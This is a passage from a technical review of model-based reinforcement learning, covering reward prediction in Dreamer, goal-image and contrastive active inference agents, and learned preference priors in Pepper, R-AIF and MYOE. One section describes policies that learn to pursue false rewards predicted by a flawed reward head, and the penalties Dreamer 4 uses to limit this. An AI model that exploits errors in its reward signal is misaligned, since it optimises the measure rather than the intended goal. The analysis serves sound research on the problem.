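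This reward is hard to predict from the current image because the agent earns it only the first time it reaches an achievement. Suppose the agent collects one piece of wood, spends it, and then collects another. The wood count on screen goes from zero to one both times, but only the first piece earns a reward. The reward head can predict this correctly only if the latent state records the earlier achievement. In Minecraft, DreamerV3's record of past item counts supplied that information directly.

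The rule also sets the relative weight of each achievement. If an agent raises its success rate at collecting wood from 90% to 95%, its expected reward goes up by 0.05, while going from 0 to 1% at collecting diamonds adds only 0.01. Hafner considers the diamond improvement more meaningful and evaluates agents with a separate score, an average of the logarithms of their success rates. On that score, the diamond improvement counts about 13 times as much as the wood improvement. As Hafner acknowledges, an agent trained on the reward therefore optimises the benchmark's score only indirectly.

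A reward rule written this way doesn't refer to latent states, so it still works if the world model changes. However, it doesn't carry over easily to a new environment. Mazzaglia and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the reward is part of the environment, so each environment has to provide its own. Outside a simulator, there may be no speed variable or event log from which to compute a reward. A reward head can instead learn from people's judgements, as in ReQueST.

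### Rewards that depend on a few pixels

A reward head can use only the information in the latent state, and an encoder trained by reconstruction may leave out small objects. Crafter's image is nine map cells wide, so each cell is about 7 pixels across and covers about 1.2% of the picture. The digit for the player's health is about that size or smaller, yet every change in it changes the reward by 0.1. If the encoder leaves out the digit, the reward head has to rely on context, such as a zombie standing nearby.

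Dreamer's published results give some indirect evidence of this problem. In the Atari games Breakout and Pong, points depend on a ball only a few pixels wide. After two hours of play, the 2023 version of DreamerV3 scored 10 in Breakout, compared with 84 for the transformer-based world model IRIS and 30 for a human player. In Pong, Dreamer scored −4 and IRIS 15. With 200 million frames of training, Dreamer reached 384 in Breakout and 20 in Pong, where the maximum is 21. A poorly represented ball would explain the slow start, but the paper doesn't identify a cause. IRIS also learns its image codes by reconstruction, so reconstruction alone can't explain the difference.

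Dreamer 4 is a clearer case of a small detail going wrong. A person playing inside its world model with mouse and keyboard completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 for the best earlier model. But Hafner and colleagues report that inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. The icons for these items are small, but they determine what the player can craft. Eight of Dreamer 4's 20 reward tasks are crafting tasks, so a wrong icon can make an imagined reward possible or impossible. The paper doesn't measure how often this happened.

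The reward loss is the most direct remedy, because rewards are harder to predict when the encoder discards the health digit. Its weakness is that rewards can be rare. A Minecraft episode lasts up to 36,000 steps and contains at most 12 milestone rewards. In the experiment that blocked training signals, reward and value signals improved performance on only some tasks.

DreamerV3 also limits how strongly training simplifies its latent states. The loss that makes them more predictable has a weight of only 0.1, and it switches off once the difference between predicted and actual latent states falls below a threshold. Hafner and colleagues designed this partly for games in which individual pixels matter. Removing these adjustments hurt average performance more than removing any of the paper's other stabilising techniques, but that average doesn't show the effect on tasks with small objects in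 particular.

Dreamer 4 uses larger images and adds a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features a trained vision network extracts from them. Increasing the number of image tokens per frame from 64 to 256 lowered a standard measure of video error from 91 to 57, but the inventory errors remained in the finished model. DreamerV3 avoids these errors only because it receives item counts directly from the game's symbolic state.

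### Policies that find false rewards

The reward head can also make the opposite error and predict a reward where there is none. In the three-step example, suppose the second reward should have been 0 but the head predicted 1. The error raises the first action's return from 0.917 to 1.864. Because the critic expected 1.6, training makes the action more likely when it should make it less likely. The actor then visits that part of the latent space more often in imagination, and nothing in the rollout shows that the predicted reward is wrong.

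Hafner and colleagues saw a mild form of this in DreamerV3. At the start of training, randomly initialised reward heads and critics could predict large rewards that didn't exist, which delayed learning. Initialising the final layer of each network to zero fixed this, because every prediction then starts at zero. The fix helps only early in training. A head can still develop errors later, such as in situations that are rare in its training data.

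DreamerV3 has further protection because it keeps playing during training. If the actor learns to pursue a reward that the reward head predicts wrongly, it will try to reach that reward in the real environment and fail, and the reward head will then train on the failure. The critic also learns partly from real experience and rewards. Dreamer 4 gets no such correction because it never acts in the game during training.

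Its designers therefore restrict both the world model and the policy. Half of the training data consists of recordings in which a player completes one of the tasks. A world model trained on those would predict success too often, a problem the researchers call "optimistic generations", so they train its predictions only on the other half, an unfiltered sample. They also prevent the task label from influencing its predictions. Otherwise the model could learn that a player with the task "mine diamond" tends to find diamonds, and predict a diamond whatever the player does.

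The restriction on the policy is a penalty equal to 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the copied human behaviour. Suppose there are two possible actions and the trained policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If human players choose one of them 20% of the time, the penalty is about 0.07. If they choose it 0.1% of the time, the penalty is about 0.83. The policy therefore incurs a large penalty for pursuing a false reward if doing so requires very unusual behaviour, but only a small one if the behaviour is close to ordinary human play. The penalty also discourages good strategies that people rarely use.

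Dreamer 4's policy update uses only whether an action did better or worse than expected, not by how much. This was meant to balance tasks with different reward sizes. It should also limit the harm from a greatly exaggerated reward, although a false reward can still make a bad action look better than expected.

These measures seem to have been good enough for this task. After training in imagination, the policy's success rate in Minecraft rose from 16.9% to 29.0% for the iron pickaxe, and successful agents reached that item in 13.3 minutes on average, down from 17.0. The success rate should have fallen if the policy had mainly learned to exploit errors in the reward head. None of the agents in the comparison trained in imagination without the penalty, so the results don't show how much the penalty contributed or how many false rewards the policy still pursued.

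## Contrastive Active Inference: a picture as the preferred outcome

Dreamer's reward has to come from a program, but someone can make a goal image by capturing the environment in the desired state. In *Contrastive Active Inference*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021) tested whether an active inference agent could learn a task from a single goal image of 64 by 64 pixels, without any reward.

The experiment compared two ways of using the picture. A likelihood-based agent reconstructs the futures it imagines and compares them with the goal pixel by pixel. A contrastive agent skips the reconstruction and scores how well a latent state matches the goal image. The experiment also included two agents that received the usual reward: Dreamer, in a version older than DreamerV3, and Contrastive Dreamer, which learns its latent states without reconstructing images. All four agents had similar networks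 and the same training routine, in which an actor learns from imagined rollouts.

### Comparing pictures pixel by pixel

The likelihood-based agent minimises expected free energy in its standard form, plus a small bonus for varied actions. Its preference prior is a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, centred on the pixel values of the goal image $\tilde o$:

$$\ln \tilde p(o) = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{12{,}288} |o_i - \tilde o_i| + \text{constant}$$

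The constant $b$ sets how strict the preference is. To use this formula, the agent has to decode every imagined latent state into a full image and add up the differences over all 12,288 numbers.

In the white-dot example, the slightly brighter background adds almost 13 times as much to this sum as a dot in the wrong cell (1,224 against 96). With squared differences, it added only about 1.3 times as much. Mazzaglia and colleagues also tried a Gaussian, which uses squared differences, and got similar results.

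Pixel differences can also be a poor measure of how many actions remain. If the goal is behind a door, an agent standing in front of the door sees an image very unlike the goal image, even though the agent may be one action from the goal.

### Matching a latent state to the picture

The contrastive agent has no decoder. Instead it learns a matching score for an image $o$ and a latent state $s$:

$$f(o,s) = h(o)^\top g(s)$$

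$h$ and $g$ are small networks that turn the image and the latent state into vectors of the same length, and the score $f$ is their dot product. Training raises the score for a latent state paired with its own image and lowers it for the same state paired with other images. In the Reacher experiments, each training batch held 30 sequences of 30 frames, so every state had one correct image and 899 wrong ones, 29 of them from the same episode. With enough training, $f$ approximates the logarithm of how much more likely an image is in that state than in general.

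To act, the agent puts the goal image in place of the current one. It minimises

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{NCE}} = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde o, s_t)\big]}_{\text{match with the goal}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(o_j, s_t)}\Big]}_{\text{match with other images}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(q(a_t\mid s_t))\big]}_{\text{variety of actions}}$$

The goal term lowers the loss for imagined states that match the goal image. The comparison term raises the loss for states that match $K$ other images, so a state can't do well by matching everything. If a state scores 3 against the goal and 3 against every other image, the two terms cancel and the loss is 0. A state that scores 2 against the goal and 0 against the others has a loss of −2, so the agent prefers it despite the weaker match. The last term rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied,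 but its weight in the implementation is only 0.0003.

Deriving this formula from expected free energy produces an extra term for the gap between the future states the agent prefers and those its world model predicts. Mazzaglia and colleagues assume this gap is zero, so the agent can reach its goal only by choosing different actions. Otherwise, it could lower its loss by predicting that the world will behave more conveniently than it does.

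The same picture still works after the world model is retrained, because $h$ and $g$ are trained with it. But changing the picture requires retraining the actor, as changing the reward does in Dreamer.

The contrastive approach also takes much less computation, because scoring requires about a fourteenth of the arithmetic that decoding does. The contrastive agents used 16% less computing time than Dreamer, while the likelihood-based agent used more than three times as much as Dreamer because it also decodes images during actor training.

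### Results on MiniGrid and Reacher

In the MiniGrid tasks, the agent is a red arrow that has to reach a green square in an empty grid. It sees only the part of the grid around it. The goal image shows the arrow on the green square. In the Reacher tasks, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a two-link arm has to put its tip inside a target sphere, which is smaller in the Hard version than in the Easy one. Distracting Reacher changes the colours and camera angle of the Easy version and plays a video behind the arm.

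| Agent | Goal | MiniGrid, 8 by 8 | Reacher Easy and Hard | Distracting Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Reward | Learned quickly | Succeeded | Failed |
| Contrastive Dreamer | Reward | Learned quickly | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Likelihood-based | Goal image | Mostly below 0.4 out of 1 | Failed in every run | Failed |
| Contrastive | Goal image | Approached the Dreamers | Succeeded, and fastest | Succeeded |

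On Reacher, the contrastive agent learned faster than the agents that had the reward, probably because the reward is zero until the tip touches the sphere. But the comparison favours the picture in that Mazzaglia and colleagues fixed the sphere's position, since a picture of the arm at one target would be the wrong goal for another. A reward program wouldn't need a fixed target because it can read the sphere's position.

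The likelihood-based agent failed on Reacher because the arm covers so few pixels. Mazzaglia and colleagues compared each agent's preferences across several arm poses, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The likelihood-based agent gave a pose quite different from the goal a score of 0.98, against 1.00 for the goal itself. Nearly all of the picture is static background, which matches the goal image whatever the arm's pose, and an actor can learn very little from a difference of 0.02. The contrastive agent's scores dropped clearly as the pose moved away from the goal.

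The world model was probably good enough, so the pixel comparison is the more likely cause of the failure. Dreamer also learned by reconstruction, and it succeeded on both plain Reacher tasks, so its latent state must have contained the arm's pose. (Dreamer's model also trained on rewards, which may have helped.)

On MiniGrid, the likelihood-based agent gave a strong signal at the goal and little guidance elsewhere. The contrastive agent rated all four corners of the grid highly, with the steepest rise near the green goal corner. Mazzaglia and colleagues see this as a sign that it had learned something about the meaning of the scene, since the other corners are conceptually similar to the goal. But the contrastive score measures resemblance, so an agent that follows it could be led towards the opposite corner, which is the furthest cell from the goal.

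### A goal picture with the wrong background

In Distracting Reacher, the background changed between episodes, so no single goal image could show the right one every time. Mazzaglia and colleagues therefore reused the goal image from the ordinary task, which has a plain blue background. The contrastive agent succeeded even though this image never exactly matched the environment.

Dreamer's failure on the same task helps explain this. Its reconstructions captured many details of the background video but missed crucial information about the arm. The contrastive agent only has to tell the right image from the wrong ones, not reproduce the video. Wrong images from the same episode show similar scenery, so the arm's pose is one of the more useful clues. A score based largely on the pose will still work when the goal image has a different background.

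This is encouraging evidence, but it comes from one task, in the "easy" version of the distractions, with only four background videos. The tolerance to changes in the background also depends on which features happen to distinguish the images in training. If a person cared about the background, for example because the goal was to turn on a light, this tolerance would be a fault.

### When the agent has never seen the goal

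Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that an agent that has never seen the desired outcome may settle for the most similar state it knows. Judging by the MiniGrid scores, an agent that had never found the green square could stop in another corner. Each experimental run began with 50 episodes of random actions, which probably showed the agent much of such a small environment. The researchers concluded that the method needs good exploratory data and proposed combining it with an agent that explores.

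Expected free energy is supposed to supply that exploration through its information term, but the contrastive objective omits this term, as Nuijten and de Vries (2026) point out in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*. They tested the effect of such a term in their own agent, on four control problems where the reward is constant except near the goal. With the term, the agent kept a pendulum upright for 75% of its tenth episode. Without it, the agent never reached the goal in that episode on three of the four problems, even though random actions sometimes do. On one of those three, a two-link swinging arm, the agent had by then visited 17% of the possible situations with the term and 0.2% without it.

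On the fourth problem, balancing a pole on a cart, however, both agents did equally well. Random movements often swing the pole upright, so both came across the goal by accident.

These agents received short lists of measurements instead of images, and a reward function instead of a picture of the goal, so the result doesn't directly apply here. Without exploration, they stayed near the start because every plan they could imagine looked equally good. A contrastive agent could at least favor plans whose imagined outcomes look more like the goal. This would help only if the states that look most like the goal are on the way to it.

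### From simulation to real robots

Fujii, Isomura and Murata (2024) later moved the contrastive method from simulation to a real robot. In *Real-World Robot Control Based on Contrastive Deep Active Inference With Demonstrations*, they combined it with human demonstrations on a task that involved reaching for objects. The robot succeeded about 96% of the time, compared with at most 71% with earlier methods.

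Reconstruction still seems useful, though. Murata (2026), in *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems*, describes reconstruction as better at capturing large structures such as the background, and contrastive learning as better at capturing small objects. In simulated tests on Reacher Hard and a ball-in-cup task, agents trained on a mixture of the two did best.

Fujii and Murata (2025) returned to matching pixels in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*. Their robot arm works at a table with a dish, a pot, a pan, a pot lid and one or two coloured balls. Its goal is a camera image, such as one showing the blue ball in the pan. The preference prior is a Gaussian centred on that image, so the preference term is the squared pixel difference multiplied by $-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the preference.

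The main change is in what the robot compares with the picture. From recorded demonstrations, it learns 64 abstract actions, each a code for a whole movement of about 50 time steps, such as carrying a ball from the dish to the pan. Its world model has a temporal hierarchy: a slow state, meant to track things like where the balls are, and a fast state for passing details. To choose an action, the robot does the following:

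1. It predicts the slow state at the end of each of the 64 abstract actions, in a single jump.
2. It decodes each prediction into an image of 64 by 80 pixels.
3. It calculates the expected free energy of each image, from the pixel difference and the expected information.
4. It carries out the action with the lowest score.

Evaluating all 64 actions takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 72 milliseconds when the model predicts every time step in between. The robot can also use a new goal picture without retraining, because it makes the comparison when it acts.

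Fujii and Murata ran 140 trials with balls and 24 with the lid. The baseline was a diffusion policy, a network that generates movements directly from recent images and the goal image. They also removed parts of their own system to see what each contributed.

| System | Red ball | Blue ball | Open lid | Close lid | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.4% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 100% | 70.7% |
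| No slow and fast states | 41.4% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| No single-jump prediction | 40.0% | 21.4% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 37.2% |
| Diffusion policy | 18.6% | 25.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 24.4% |

So matching pixels can work. It probably works here because this robot's comparison is much easier than the Reacher agent's. The Reacher agent had to learn from slight differences between neighbouring arm poses, while this robot only has to pick the best of 64 finished movements, seen by a fixed camera. A small difference is enough if it favours the right movement.

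Results on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, suggest where this stops working. The system opened and closed a drawer in 93.8% of trials but never managed to switch a lightbulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did in 52.6% of trials. Across all tasks, their success rates were similar, at 37.5% and 34.8%. A bulb takes up little of an image, so the pixel comparison may have caused these failures too, but Fujii and Murata don't analyse them.

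On the real robot, most failures came from wrong predictions. The model sometimes predicted that the target object would arrive in the right place even though the gripper had grasped nothing, and in one case it predicted red balls when only a blue one was present. Even a perfect match with the goal image can mislead the agent if the predicted image is wrong, much as a false reward misleads Dreamer.

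Fujii and Murata also tested exploration. With the lid closed, the robot couldn't know whether the pot held a red ball. It could move the blue ball to its goal or open the lid to look. With $\gamma = 100$ it moved the ball, and with $\gamma = 0.0001$ it opened the lid. The reported scores imply squared pixel differences of about 421 and 1,450 for the two actions, but information values of only about 4.7 and 6.3. On those figures, the robot would switch at a $\gamma$ of around 0.0015. The experiment therefore shows that the robot can explore when the goal has almost no influence, as it does at the lower setting. Fujii and Murata acknowledge that they set $\gamma$ by hand and didn't test whether exploring helps the robot complete a task.

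An experiment with a wheeled robot from the same laboratory gives better evidence on that point. In *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model*, Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues (2025) had the robot navigate a room to the place shown in a goal image. It succeeded in 75% of trials with the information term and 53% without it. When the robot started facing a wall lined with similar chairs and couldn't determine its location, the success rates were 78% and 28%. The researchers still scheduled the balance between the goal and information terms by hand, increasing the goal's weight during each trial.

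This robot decodes its predictions into images, then uses a network to convert them and the goal image into codes, which it compares instead of raw pixels. The network is trained to give similar codes to pictures of nearby places, so the comparison reflects physical distance, but it is reliable only for scenes like those in its training data. When Yokozawa and colleagues added stools to the room and, in most trials, changed the colours of stools visible from the start or the goal, the success rate fell to 37.5%.

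## Pepper and R-AIF: preferences placed on latent states

A preference prior over latent states is convenient for a planner, but someone has to decide which of the unlabelled states to prefer. Researchers have mostly had the agent learn this preference from its own experience or from recordings of successful behaviour.

### Pepper: counting visits to latent categories

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) added a preference-learning mechanism called Pepper to DreamerV2. They trained a world model, froze its weights, and replaced Dreamer's actor with a planner that searches up to 15 steps ahead for actions with low expected free energy. Over the next 50 episodes, the agent updated only its preference prior.

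The latent state has 50 entries, and each entry takes one of 64 categories (32 in the second environment). For every entry, Pepper keeps a count $d_j$ for each category $j$, starting at 1. If category $j$ occurs $n_j$ times in an episode, Pepper updates the count and the average preference as follows:

$$d_j \leftarrow d_j + \alpha\, n_j, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde p(s=j)\big] = \frac{d_j}{\sum_k d_k}$$

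The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much each visit adds to the counts. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution over possible preference priors, and the agent draws a prior from it when it plans. These draws differ widely at first and become nearly identical as the counts grow, so the preference becomes more definite as the agent gains experience.

Take one entry with four categories, and let $\alpha = 1$. The counts start at (1, 1, 1, 1), so each category has a preference of 0.25. In a ten-step episode, the agent is in category 1 seven times, in category 2 twice and in category 3 once. The counts become (8, 3, 2, 1), and the average preferences are 0.57, 0.21, 0.14 and 0.07. If the agent spends the whole of the next episode in category 1, the counts become (18, 3, 2, 1) and the preference for category 1 rises to 0.75. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first episode would have raised it only from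 0.25 to 0.34. (The paper gives no value for $\alpha$.)

The planner's score includes the divergence between predicted and preferred latent states, so each visit to a category improves the score of further visits. The information term can still lead the agent away from familiar states.

### What the Pepper agents came to prefer

FrozenLake is a grid game in which the player normally earns a reward for reaching a goal tile and a penalty for stepping into a hole. Sajid and colleagues removed the reward signal and ran ten agents on 16 by 16 grids. When the map stayed the same, every agent ended up moving around within a small patch of it.

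In other runs, the map changed every 40, 20 or 10 steps, or at every step. To measure exploration, the researchers compared an agent's routes in different episodes by their Hausdorff distance, which is large if some position on one route is far from every position on the other. Exploration was greatest when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, the agents again repeated themselves, heading straight for one of two locations depending on where they started. A likely reason is that Pepper counts the latent states the model predicts from memory, and these varied much less than the states it inferred from each new image.

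Some of the extra exploration may come from the experimental set-up. Agents on the unchanging map always started in the same place, while the others started somewhere new in each episode, so their routes would differ whatever they preferred. Agents without preference learning also explored more when the map changed. The varied starting points make it harder to explain why agents returned to fixed habits on the fastest-changing map, since those agents had them too.

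Pepper can also count the rewards an agent receives instead of its latent states. The agent then comes to prefer whichever reward it receives most often, which isn't necessarily a high one. Most FrozenLake tiles were neutral, so preferences built up mainly for the neutral tile, although some agents preferred the sub-goal tiles.

The second environment, TileWorld, is a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and red and green floor tiles, which the agent sees as 32-by-32-pixel images. When the floor kept changing, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible states, the accuracy of the model's predictions and how quickly the agents accumulated views of the walls. The test used only three agents, but the outcome is unsurprising given the mechanism.

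Such an agent comes to prefer what is familiar. This may help it stay in conditions it can cope with, but it need not be what anyone wanted. The designer can adjust how firmly the agent holds its preferences. When Sajid and colleagues erased the counts every five episodes, the agents kept exploring. But this adjustment doesn't specify what the agent should prefer. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that removing the reward removes the designer's only clear means of controlling the agent. They advise against using Pepper in settings such as autonomous vehicles unless someone supervises the learning of precise preferences.

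### Preferences from demonstrations

One form of supervision fills the preference prior with states from a person's behaviour instead of the agent's own. Çatal, Nauta and colleagues (2019) did this in *Bayesian Policy Selection Using Active Inference* for the mountain car problem, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed.

The researchers trained a world model on random driving, using noisy sensor readings instead of images and no direct measurement of speed. They then drove the car to the top themselves five times and used the resulting latent states to define a preferred distribution for each time step. The distribution was broad at the start and narrow at the end, when the car should be at the top. A policy trained to minimise expected free energy under this preference reached the top from every starting position they tried.

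A preference over latent states has an advantage here because the latent state can include the car's speed, which no single observation shows. The preference can therefore favour moving fast through the valley as well as being at the top.

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, also learned from demonstrations but placed the preference on observations. They trained a network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive expert observations to represent $\tilde p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t)$, the distribution over what an expert would observe next given the current observation. An agent with a fixed preference for the goal position learned little on mountain car, probably because the car has to move away from the goal before it can reach the goal. The learned preference can favour backing up when the car is in the valley.

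Copying the expert's actions did about as well on mountain car and better on balancing a pole. But the preference needs only the expert's observations, which may be all that's available, as with a video of a person doing the task. Shin and colleagues tested it only on short lists of measurements. With images, the network would have to represent which pictures are likely to come next, which is much harder.

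### R-AIF: a preferred next state at every step

*R-AIF* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended preference learning to simulated robots that see only camera images and receive sparse rewards. In most of the tasks, the reward is −1 at every step until the robot succeeds and 0 when it does. The target also varies, so a single goal image wouldn't work.

R-AIF, short for robust active inference, has a world model much like Dreamer's and a second recurrent network, the preference model. The preference model takes the current image and predicts a sequence of latent states that a successful episode would pass through. It doesn't take actions as input, because it predicts where the robot should be, not how to get there.

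It learns from a few demonstrations and from the robot's own episodes. After each episode, every time step gets a preference rate $\rho_t$. In a successful episode, the rate is positive, highest at the moment of success and smaller for earlier steps. In a failed episode it is negative and strongest at the end. The preference model then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathbf{1}[\rho_t>0]\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(s_t\mid o_t)\,\|\,p_\phi(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\big) \;-\; \rho_t\,\mathrm{sim}(\hat s_t, s_t)$$

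The first term applies only when the rate is positive. It trains the model's prediction of the next state in a successful episode ($p_\phi$) to match what the model infers once it has the image ($q_\phi$). In the second term, $\hat s_t$ is the preference model's latent state, $s_t$ is the world model's, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. If $\rho_t = 0.5$, raising the similarity from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.3. If $\rho_t = -0.5$, the same change raises the loss by 0.3, so training pushes the two states apart.

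The robot's policy learns from imagined rollouts, as in Dreamer. Each imagined step scores

$$r_\tau + \mathrm{sim}(s_\tau, \hat s_\tau) - \mathrm{IG}_\tau$$

where $\hat s_\tau$ is now the predicted preferred state. Suppose two imagined states are both far from success, so each has a reward of −1, but their similarities to the preferred state are 0.3 and 0.8. Ignoring the last term, they score −0.7 and −0.2, which gives the policy a direction long before it ever reaches the goal.

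$\mathrm{IG}$ is the information a step would give about the model's parameters. Expected free energy usually favours such information, but R-AIF subtracts it because Nguyen and colleagues want the robot to take actions whose results it can predict. Small bonuses for varied actions and uncertain outcomes maintain some exploration.

The world model's decoder can turn each preferred state into an image, so a person can see what the robot is aiming for at each moment. Pepper's table of counts doesn't allow this.

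The researchers tested R-AIF on mountain car, 13 tasks from the robot-arm benchmark Meta-World and two from another simulator, robosuite. The demonstrations amounted to about 22 episodes for mountain car, 6 for Meta-World and 40 for robosuite. They came from agents trained on the symbolic state. These are success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over four runs:

| Task | R-AIF | DreamerV3 |
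|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 100% | 90% |
| Meta-World, average of 13 tasks | 78% | 66% |
| Meta-World, push an object | 60% | 10% |
| Meta-World, pick and place | 10% | 0% |
| robosuite, open a door | 100% | 0% |
| robosuite, lift a block | 40% | 0% |

Two earlier active inference agents averaged 28% and 20% on Meta-World. But the comparison with DreamerV3 probably overstates the benefit of the preference model. The demonstrations were meant for R-AIF, while DreamerV3 seems to have had to find its first successes by chance. It never found any on the robosuite tasks, so any method that used 40 successful episodes might have beaten it there. On the six Meta-World tasks that both agents solved every time, DreamerV3 earned slightly higher returns on four. The learned preference therefore seems to help more with finding the goal than with reaching it quickly.

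### Preference regret

In April 2026, a team including two of R-AIF's researchers published *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy Under Limited Demonstration Data Through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues), which compares agents that could all use the same demonstrations, five episodes per environment. The team again trains a model to predict preferred latent states, using only successful episodes. Because several routes can lead to the same goal, the model predicts a weighted mixture of possibilities. It can also take a goal as input, such as a picture or an instruction in words.

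Their agent, MYOE, doesn't reward similarity between latent states. Instead, a reward head predicts a reward $r^o$ for the state the agent imagines reaching and a reward $r^p$ for the preferred state. The difference $r^p - r^o$ is the preference regret, and each imagined step scores

$$R = r^o - (r^p - r^o) + \alpha H$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty of the predicted state and $\alpha$ is about 0.0003. If the agent expects a reward of 0.2 and the preferred state promises 0.9, the score is about −0.5. If the agent has found something better than the demonstrations and the two numbers are reversed, the score is about 1.6. A poor demonstration therefore shouldn't hold the agent back, whereas R-AIF's similarity term would keep pulling it towards the demonstrated states.

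The regret itself may not steer the agent towards its preferences. The preference model doesn't take the agent's next action as a direct input. If its prediction is the same whichever action the agent chooses, $r^p$ lowers the score of every action equally and leaves their order unchanged. The preferences can still guide behaviour because the policy receives the preferred state as an input. MYOE is also trained to imitate the demonstrated actions.

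MYOE's success rate averaged 88% on 32 simulated tasks, compared with 52% for a version of DreamerV3 that also imitated the same demonstrations. This comparison is better evidence for learned preferences than R-AIF's, though all the agents received measurements of the robot and objects along with the images. MYOE did poorly on inserting a peg (8%) and kicking a ball into a goal (30%). Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the ball task is hard because small objects cover few pixels.

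The advantage was smaller on real robots, which had 125 training episodes each. One arm picked up a block in 89% of trials, against 81% for the best alternative. Another reached a target position in 34%, against 29%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Keeping preferences on observations

Nuijten and de Vries take the opposite position in their November 2026 work on exploration. They "never place preferences on the latent state" because its coordinates are learned and have no fixed meaning. Their preference prior is over the observation $y$:

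$$\hat p(y) \propto \exp(r(y)) = 0.001 + \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(y)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

Here $d(y)$ is the distance from the goal and $w$ is the width of the goal region. The preference peaks at the goal and levels off to a constant floor away from it. Its logarithm is about 6.9 higher at the goal than far away. One width from the goal, the logarithm has fallen by only 0.5, but five widths away it is nearly flat, so better and worse positions score almost the same.

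The researchers give the agent this function, which defines what counts as success. The agent still has to learn how its actions change the world and where in its latent space the preferred observations occur. The table shows the share of the tenth episode that each agent spent at the goal, averaged over ten runs. PETS is a planner that uses several learned models at once. Here it also has an exploration bonus tuned separately for each problem.

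| Problem | Numbers in each observation | Full agent | Without the information term | PETS with bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 2 | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Two-link arm | 6 | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Pole on a cart | 5 | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

The mountain car results are a poor measure of control. In this version, a car that passes the hilltop rolls to the edge of the track and stays there unless it drives back, so even random actions score 32%.

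The researchers varied the strength of the preference on three problems. The agent succeeded in every run with the standard strength and with preferences up to ten times stronger. With a preference ten times weaker, it kept exploring in some runs instead of staying at the goal, and succeeded in only four of six runs on the pendulum and two of six on the cart.

These results don't show that the same approach would work with images. Each number the agent observes has a known meaning, such as the cosine of the pendulum's angle, so a programmer can write $d(y)$ in one line. There is no such simple rule for camera images. Nuijten and de Vries also expect the right balance between preference and information to change on larger problems, because the information terms grow with the number of dimensions and the preference doesn't. They didn't test a version of their agent with latent preferences,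 so their case against such preferences rests on the argument about coordinates, not an experiment.

### What happens when the encoder changes

Their agent does show how an observation preference can remain valid through retraining. It retrains its networks every 100 steps, which changes the latent space, and then re-infers its current latent state from the episode's observations so far. The preference doesn't have to change because it is defined on observations. In runs of 100 episodes on the pendulum, the agent retrained about 300 times, and its share of time at the goal rose from 73% in the tenth episode to 82% over the last ten. The information term also remains valid, since the amount of information an agent expects to gain about its model doesn't depend on which coordinates the latent space uses.

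Pepper's counts would no longer match the right situations if retraining changed what the categories mean. If the agent with counts (18, 3, 2, 1) gets a retrained encoder that swaps categories 1 and 4, the new model can predict just as well, but the preference of 0.75 now applies to the situation the agent had never visited. Pepper avoids the problem by freezing the encoder, but its world model then can't learn from anything new.

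If someone has kept the images, the agent can encode them again and recount, but the preference may still change because a new encoder can group the images differently. Suppose category 1 stood for a grey wall, and the new encoder has separate categories for near and distant walls. The 17 visits might split into 8 near and 9 distant, which gives counts of 9 and 10 for the walls and leaves the other categories at 3, 2 and 1. The preference for a nearby wall falls from 0.75 to 0.36, although the agent's experience is the same.

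Çatal and colleagues' preference could be rebuilt in a similar way by encoding the five recorded drives again. R-AIF does something like this continuously. Its preference model trains alongside the world model and is always compared with the current encoder's latent states, so it can follow gradual changes. If the encoder were suddenly replaced, the preference model would still target states from the old latent space until it had retrained. The robot experiments didn't test this, because both models learned together from the start.

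Each of these repairs uses the recordings to specify the goal again for a new encoder. R-AIF also needs labels for which episodes succeeded. In the experiments, these labels came from the simulator's symbolic state, but a robot outside a simulator would need another source, such as the human judgements that ReQueST collects.

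## LEXA: which part of a goal picture counts

A goal image of a kettle on a stove also shows where the robot's arm was. The image doesn't specify how much the kettle and the arm each matter, so the agent has to decide how to weight them.

Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, ran into this problem with LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), an agent built on Dreamer. LEXA trains without rewards or demonstrations, then takes a goal image as its task. They tried two ways of measuring how close the agent is to its goal. One worked better on robots that handle objects, and the other on robots that only have to pose.

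### An explorer and an achiever

LEXA trains two policies inside one world model. One of them, the explorer, looks for situations that the model can't yet predict. Several small networks, which start from different random weights, each predict the next latent state, and the explorer's reward is the variance of their predictions. The predictions are similar in familiar situations and differ in new ones, so the explorer gets more reward for reaching new ones.

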